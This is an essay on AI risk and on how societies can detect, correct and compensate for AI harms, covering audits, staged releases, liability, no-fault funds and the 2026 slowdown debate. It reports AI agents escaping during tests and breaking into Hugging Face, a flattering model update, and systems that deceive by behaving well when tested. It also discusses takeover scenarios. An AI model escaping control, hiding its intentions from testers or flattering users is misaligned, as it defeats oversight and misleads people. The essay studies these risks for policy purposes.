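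Cappelen and colleagues reply that people may learn too slowly, and that repeating the climb doesn't help if safety measures make each climb worse. They consider the benefits of AI too speculative to justify the risk. They agree that the police should save the village, but doubt that AI disasters are as certain or as independent as the attacks in that example. Preventing early accidents might attract investment and bring the final disaster sooner. They admit that the overall effect is complicated, so their case against safety measures is much weaker than the climber example suggests.

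The argument also doesn't apply to proposals to stop development. Chalk helps the climber go higher, but persuading her to come down does not, so the third premise is false for any ban that people obey. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt, and Cappelen and colleagues say that their own argument could support banning some AI research or restricting hardware. The argument therefore applies at most to safety measures that let companies keep building more powerful systems and do little to limit the damage when those systems fail.

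### The case that AI is a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed contrary case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Even if researchers invent new methods quickly, companies need time to turn them into useful products, and people need time to change how they work.

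In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. For almost 40 years after Edison's first power station, electricity did little to raise productivity. Factory owners benefited fully only after they redesigned their buildings and reorganised their workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that learning from failures protects people from catastrophic mistakes. Suppose somebody tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. The owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted such a machine with a power station. An AI system might behave well to gain that trust and cause harm later, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem that researchers can work on, partly by examining the system's internal workings.

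One of their own examples suggests that organisations are less careful than this. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Epic had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help predict it. Many hospitals were already using the tool when outside researchers discovered how badly it performed.

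Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend resilience, meaning preparing now for developments that nobody expects. For example, email filters and secure software protect people from fraudulent messages whether or not AI wrote them. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because this would concentrate power and leave society vulnerable to those companies' mistakes. They acknowledge that making AI widely available would be dangerous if they are wrong about superintelligence.

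The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against the view that the risks of AI lie mainly in its deployment. OpenAI's agents broke in during the company's own tests, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. But the attack also supports the emphasis that proponents of this view place on defences outside the AI company, because Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew that it was responsible.

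"AI as Normal Technology" excludes military AI from its analysis and treats social media as an exception to its optimism about markets and regulation. Crashes quickly hurt the reputation of careless makers of self-driving cars, but harm from a social media feed is hard to attribute, and regulators responded slowly. The paper predicts that some uses of AI will resemble self-driving cars and others social media. This is a considerable concession, because companion chatbots seem closer to social media.

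### Whether small failures come first

Iterative deployment means releasing successive versions to the public so that problems appear while systems are still relatively weak. OpenAI tried a cautious form of it in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version. In March 2025 the company said that in 2019 it had expected very capable AI to arrive in a single leap, and so had thought earlier systems needed unusual caution. It now expected a series of steps, with people learning from each system how to make the next one safe.

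The quick withdrawal of the flattering update shows the approach working well. But the approach depends on danger growing gradually between versions, and on companies being willing to delay the next version when the current one goes wrong.

Small accidents are likely to come first because they are more common. If the costs of AI accidents followed the pattern found for nuclear accidents, the share costing at least x times as much as the smallest accident counted would be x^(−0.55). About one in 45 would then cost at least a thousand times as much as the smallest, and there would be only an 11% chance that fewer than five smaller accidents came before the first of these.

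This is mildly reassuring, but nobody has shown that the pattern holds for AI. Yudkowsky would reply that a fatal failure would be of a different kind from the small ones, so we couldn't estimate its likelihood by counting them.

Even when small failures come first, people may not act on them. *AI Survival Stories* suggests that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if no minor change to the system could have prevented it. It cites the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and reactor accidents that held back nuclear power. But it notes that cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution about seven million, and neither has been banned.

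The successful examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Aeroplanes were about to replace airships on long routes anyway, and American orders for new reactors had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island. A technology is also easier to give up when there is a substitute, as there was for CFCs. The agent incidents of 2026 led OpenAI to pause training and tighten its security, but the pauses were short. Those incidents were fairly small, and the company could treat each one as a fault to fix.

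In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a scenario in which a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody restricts AI, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They therefore want safety researchers to consider how to turn accidents into support for a ban, as well as how to prevent them. They don't conclude that people should let any particular accident happen, since that accident may do little to bring about a ban.

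They also mention near misses as a possible trigger. Publicising the city's narrow escape would clearly be better than letting the AI destroy the city. NASA's treatment of the foam strike on Atlantis shows that organisations can ignore near misses, but that is a reason to investigate them properly.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Putting probabilities on these possibilities doesn't resolve the dispute, because the result depends almost entirely on the numbers people choose. *AI Survival Stories* considers four ways in which humanity might survive. Scientists might be unable to build extremely powerful AI, or governments might ban it. If it is built, its goals might not lead it to destroy people, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If each of these has a 50% chance of working once the previous ones have failed, the chance that AI destroys humanity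 is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. With a 10% chance for each, it is about 66%, and with a 90% chance, it is one in 10,000.

Most of the disagreements behind those numbers are about facts:

| Disputed claim | Evidence that would increase concern | Evidence that would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Small failures give warning of large ones | A severe failure unlike anything seen in earlier accidents or tests | Severe failures that closely resemble earlier, smaller ones |
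| Safety methods keep working on stronger systems | Methods that work on one generation of models repeatedly fail on the next | Developers correctly predict how a new model will fail before they test it |
| Organisations try AI in low-stakes uses first | Rapid adoption in hospitals, power grids or armed forces without thorough trials | Slow adoption in those places, with early faults leading to redesign |
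| People act on warnings | Companies resume work after incidents and the same faults return | Lasting, binding limits follow small failures or near misses |
| Institutions will go on needing people | Governments draw less of their revenue from human work and become less responsive to voters | Workers move into new jobs and keep their bargaining power |

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading someone to act against their own interests. If AI clearly beat trained people at either, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that people can stay in control would be harder to defend. They don't think experiments with small charitable donations can settle the persuasion question, because people often give to charity voluntarily.

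A good safety record is weaker evidence if an AI system might be hiding its intentions. Suppose a safe system passes every test, and a deceptive one passes 99% of them because it can tell when people are testing it. Someone who starts out thinking the two are equally likely will still put the chance of deception at about 27% after 100 passed tests. If the deceptive system would also pass every test, the chance stays at 50% no matter how many tests researchers run. They would then need a different kind of evidence, such as a reliable reading of the system's plans from its internal workings.

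## Ways to correct and compensate sooner

If people can still respond after a failure, they can shorten each part of the correction lag. But shortening one part may not shorten the others. The 737 MAX, for example, kept flying after its first crash even though Boeing and its regulator soon found a cause.

### Noticing harm

An audit lets outsiders look for faults before victims complain. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited three companies' face-analysis software and found that it misjudged the sex of up to 35% of dark-skinned women but less than 1% of light-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within seven months. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, error rates for dark-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's software, which the original audit had left out, misjudged the sex of 31% of dark-skinned women.

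That audit was easy to run because anyone could send photographs to the software and count its mistakes. An auditor can't as easily observe how months of conversation with a chatbot affect someone.

Who pays the auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit. In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

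*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI (Super Intelligence) Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The Indian experiment suggests that these auditors will be too lenient if each developer chooses and pays its own.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes closer oversight than an audit. Outside evaluators would work inside every leading AI company with much the same access as employees, so that they could examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Such evaluators might have noticed OpenAI's escaping agents before the agents reached Hugging Face.

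Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, but its record is mixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not made the bank act quickly enough.

SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* notes that AI companies still largely investigate their own breaches. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board of five members who could subpoena evidence and would publish their findings, but would have no power to regulate. The board would also collect anonymous reports of near misses, much as NASA does for pilots, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. It would cover only cybersecurity, so it could investigate a break-in by AI agents but not a chatbot's part in a teenager's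 death. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a proposal in November with support from both parties.

The United States has already tried a weaker version, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which could not compel anyone to give evidence. The government set it up in 2022, and in 2024 the board found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into officials' email. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

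Even a strong investigation body can't make anyone follow its advice. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finished its investigation a year later with 50 recommendations, and found that the FAA had ignored earlier advice to move helicopters away from the airport. The FAA and the army had agreed to close the helicopter route, but six months after the investigation ended, the NTSB's chair complained that many serious gaps remained, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026).

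The House and Senate had each passed a bill but could not agree on a common version. The FAA's head told Shepardson that his agency could require collision-warning equipment without Congress but would prefer that Congress direct it to do so (*NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, 2026).

### Establishing the cause

European law gives approved researchers a way to get internal data from social media platforms. Legislators could extend this access to chatbots, though chatbot conversations are more private than most posts. But researchers often can't use records alone to separate a product's effects from the habits of the people who choose it. They can do so if the company releases the product in stages and decides at random who gets it first.

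When Mexico introduced cash payments to poor rural families in 1998, it chose 320 of 506 communities at random to receive them first, and the rest waited about 18 months. Researchers could therefore attribute the rise in school enrolment to the payments. An AI company could release a new companion chatbot town by town in the same way, so that researchers could also measure its effects on groups of friends.

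The main difficulty is that serious harms are rare. Suppose that a share p₁ of people without the product suffer some harm each year, and a share p₂ of those with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)² people.

| Yearly harm without the product | People per group to detect a doubling | People per group to detect a 10% rise |
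|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,300 | 163,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23,500 | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 235,000 | 16.5 million |

These figures assume that the company assigns individuals rather than whole towns, which would require more people because neighbours resemble one another. A company with a billion users could run even the largest of these trials, but a hospital or university could not.

Companies already test different versions of their products on different users, so a staged release would not cost them much. They would lose some early sales, and people in the comparison group would wait longer for anything useful. The public may also dislike staged releases. In 2019 Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported that people often accept either of two policies for everyone but object to an experiment that compares them. Random assignment also would not speed up the discovery of a harm that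 takes ten years to develop.

### Deciding in advance

People argue less about withdrawing a product if they have agreed beforehand what would justify it. Medical researchers do this routinely. In 2002, researchers stopped an American trial of hormone treatment in 16,608 women about three years early because breast cancer cases had crossed a limit fixed before the trial began. Doctors soon prescribed the treatment much less. Later analyses suggested that the risks were lower for women who started soon after menopause, so some of these women probably gave up a medicine that would have helped them.

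If the FAA had promised before 2018 to ground any aircraft once its analysts forecast several fatal crashes, it would have grounded the 737 MAX three months before the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

A badly designed threshold would produce frequent false alarms. Suppose a company checks every week for six months whether reports of self-harm are unusually high, and withdraws its chatbot if they are. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless chatbot would have a 74% chance of being withdrawn (1 − 0.95²⁶). Cutting the chance to 0.2% per check lowers the total to 5%, but the company will then take longer to detect real harm.

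The thresholds that AI companies proposed in late 2026 mostly measure capability instead. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes OpenAI's suggestion that developers prove their safeguards each time their models pass a certain level of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei would let regulators block a model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, but he proposes no specific thresholds. Such rules could prevent some harm, but they would not help anyone decide when to withdraw a product that is hurting people at its current capability.

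The small-scale experiments that Gans recommends would make it easier for regulators to decide, because few people would depend on the product yet. But small trials miss rare harms. If nobody among 3,000 people suffers serious harm, the trial shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 users would. One in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users is 1.2 million people. So a small trial should usually be followed by a larger one before general release.

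Gans also wants institutions to make it easier to stop using AI. For example, a hospital could have its doctors regularly examine some patients without AI so that they keep their skills.

### Carrying out the correction

OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update in about a day because it had kept the previous version. Restoring an old version is harder when the fault disables the machines that need it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike then promised to release such updates in stages.

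A rollback also can't help with models that outsiders have copied, so people have to strengthen whatever those models might be used to attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling who can build or use a dangerous capability gets harder as the capability becomes cheaper. It recommends preparing for the capability's spread by making harmful uses more difficult, defending against them and limiting the damage afterwards. Against cloned voices, for example, a bank could stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, delay large transfers to new accounts, and refund customers who are still cheated.

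Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the time available for such work an "adaptation buffer". In a 2025 essay, she defined it as the period between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available. Developers can give defenders more time to prepare by granting them access first.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers, some of whom publish their models' weights, are six or seven months behind American ones. The buffer is therefore roughly that long, which is enough time to write most software fixes. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in other companies' products, reported that companies took an average of 52 days to fix them in 2021. Installing the fixes takes longer. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 disabled computers in British hospitals two months after Microsoft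 released the update that would have protected them.

Six months is far too short to replace a widely used cryptographic method. In 2005 researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, which programs use to check that nobody has altered a file, and the American standards agency plans to retire it completely by the end of 2030. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

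Early access has drawbacks too. The public waits for a useful product, the developer chooses which defenders get help, and each organisation with access is another place where someone might steal the product.

### Exercises and demonstrations

A staged disaster could in principle teach people what a real one would. Pilots learn this way in simulators. It is much less clear whether such exercises change government policy.

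In June 1997, in an exercise called Eligible Receiver, a National Security Agency team used freely available software to break into Pentagon networks. Eighteen months later, the Pentagon set up a task force to defend its networks. In between, teenagers had broken into some of its computers in a real attack, so the exercise was not the only reason for the task force.

American health officials spent much of 2019 rehearsing for an imagined flu pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. The exercise, Crimson Contagion, showed that agencies did not know who was in charge and that the country lacked protective equipment. The government had done little about either problem when Covid-19 arrived a few months later.

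Demonstrations by outsiders have a similar record. In 2006 journalists at the *Guardian* bought a short piece of smallpox DNA by mail order to show that sellers weren't checking orders properly. The US government published voluntary guidance for sellers in 2010. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, the country had a national policy on screening such orders by late November 2026, 20 years after the purchase. Much other evidence had accumulated by then, including warnings about AI.

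These are famous cases, and companies may act on exercises that nobody hears about. During its autumn pause, OpenAI had agents try to escape, then repaired the weaknesses it found. The people running that exercise worked for the company that could make the repairs, whereas Crimson Contagion's organisers needed money from Congress.

### Paying for the harm

Holding companies liable can bring redress fairly quickly. Character.AI, for example, settled with Megan Garcia 15 months after she sued. But a victim has to find a lawyer and usually prove that the company was at fault and caused the harm.

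Legislators can lighten that burden. A revised EU directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026 and covers software, including AI. It lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would help organisations like those whose systems OpenAI's agents entered.

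Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that obeying safety regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both think liability is necessary but not sufficient. A company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less as the possible damage grows.

Insurance can ensure that money is available for compensation, and insurers have reason to demand precautions. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers employed engineers to inspect their customers' boilers. But insurers need past claims to set a price, and AI has produced few. From January 2026, American insurers could use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general business policies.

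Owners of American nuclear reactors must arrange compensation before an accident happens. They must buy private insurance and promise to contribute to a shared pool, worth about $16 billion, if an accident at any plant costs more than the insurance covers. Within days of the Three Mile Island accident, insurers were paying evacuated families. If the costs of an accident exceeded the pool's limit, Congress would have to decide who pays the rest.

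### The vaccine injury programme

A no-fault fund pays victims without requiring them to show that anyone did wrong. Congress created one for childhood vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the business. The money comes from a tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents.

Families bring claims against the government in a special court. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. If a child goes into anaphylactic shock within four hours of a measles vaccination, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows otherwise. For injuries not on the table, the family has to prove that the vaccine was the cause. The fund pays medical costs and lost earnings, and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It normally pays the lawyers too, even when a reasonable claim fails.

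By 2025 the programme had paid more than $5 billion on about 12,000 claims. But in 2014 the Government Accountability Office found that most claims filed since 1999 had taken several years, often because the parties disputed injuries not listed in the table. Congress has never raised the $250,000 limit, which has lost well over half its value to inflation.

The design of a compensation programme affects how many injured people it helps. Americans injured by Covid-19 vaccines had to use a different programme from the one that covers most routine vaccines. It gives them only a year to apply, has no table of injuries presumed to be caused by these vaccines, and does not pay lawyers' fees. By 2025 it had compensated a few dozen of the more than 13,000 people who had applied.

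An AI compensation fund would be easy to finance. An annual levy of $1 for each of ChatGPT's weekly users would raise $1.2 billion a year, enough for 4,800 awards of $250,000. Writing the table of covered injuries would be much harder. It could include intrusions by an agent, if the developer's records identified the agent, or sexual images that a chatbot had posted publicly. Depression would be hard to include because it has many causes and no fixed delay after a conversation. Vaccine injuries are easier to attribute because someone records the date of the dose and most of the listed injuries follow soon after.

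The vaccine fund also protects manufacturers from most lawsuits. Congress accepted that because it wanted them to keep making vaccines and because regulators test every vaccine before sale. Neither reason applies to companion chatbots, so an AI fund should let victims sue as well, or charge companies with worse records a higher levy.

### Moral repair

*When Algorithms Fail* (Wong and Rieder, 2025) argues that efforts to prevent harm from algorithms have left little thought for people already harmed, who need more than money and corrected decisions. Its example is the algorithm that the regulator Ofqual used to set grades in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled British school exams. The algorithm based grades partly on each school's past results and marked down many students. The authorities abandoned it within days of publishing the grades, but Wong and Rieder find lasting effects on students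 and teachers in Bangladesh, where some schools teach for British qualifications.

Measured by correction lag, this was one of the fastest corrections of harm from an algorithm. Wong and Rieder would still call it incomplete. They borrow the idea of moral repair from the philosopher Margaret Walker and ask that the people responsible be identified and held to account, including those who approved the algorithm as well as those who built it. Those people should admit what they did, apologise, make amends and give assurances that it won't happen again. The community should reaffirm the standards that the algorithm violated, so that victims have grounds to trust the community again. Where possible, victims and wrongdoers should reach some mutual respect.

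Wong and Rieder acknowledge that opaque systems make responsibility hard to assign. Companies also fear that an apology will cost them in court, and Meta denied wrongdoing when it agreed to pay the American states. But admitting fault may cost less than companies fear. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation. New claims then fell by about a third, and the median time to resolve one fell from 16 months to 11. Claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too, so the policy may not explain all of the improvement, but it evidently did not cause a surge in lawsuits.

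### Slowing down

Slower development would give all these measures more time to work. The models of the best deployment speed differ on when slowing down is worthwhile, but in 2026 people inside the industry began asking for slower development.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would require. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

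Amodei's September essay called for slower progress because AI was increasingly building its own successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have been nearly useless because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers from such weak models, but that a year or two of extra study now could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democracies, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

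Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours one Saturday.

President Trump objects to a slowdown on competitive grounds, since he regards AI as critical to America's position in the world. Amodei shares enough of this worry to oppose a full pause. ChinaTalk's analysis suggests that a moderate slowdown would reduce America's lead by less than many people assume. It estimates that Chinese companies would be 13 or 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it. Limiting American companies' computing power would reduce the lead more, but probably not eliminate it. These are estimates about an untried policy, but they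 counter the simplest version of the objection, which assumes that China would continue at the same speed.

A better objection to delaying AI is that it would postpone the benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a year's delay led to a million deaths that faster AI would have prevented. The delay would still save lives on average if it reduced the chance of a disaster that killed all eight billion people by more than one in 8,000. People who think such a disaster is practically impossible will reject the delay, and so should anyone who expects the companies to waste the year.

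Other critics think the proposals are too weak. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out principles for a law, including a limit on how quickly AI may be used to build better AI. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. If each generation takes six months, a 90-day wait would at most reduce the number of generations in three years from six to four, and the real reduction would be smaller because work that did not use the new model could continue. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called these waiting periods "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Two researchers at the AI Futures Project warned that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be, so approving models one at a time could mean approving dangerous development.

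Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked the essay but criticized Anthropic's lobbying. He said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported would restrict the government's power to block dangerous models. The criticism is serious, and Anthropic could answer it by backing a strong bill.

By early December 2026 the slowdown was voluntary. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, but it had released two new models in November, and Google had released one.

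No federal law required any of this. The accord that the leading companies signed with Trump in September is voluntary. Three bills before Congress would create a regulator able to block dangerous models, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently. Of the three regulatory bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and only it deals directly with the speed of development, by letting the government limit how fast a company's models improve. Most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after it passed. In that time OpenAI, at its usual pace, would have released three more leading models.

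In a September poll, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Those seats are enough to pass a bill in the House, but Democrats would need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and more to override a veto.
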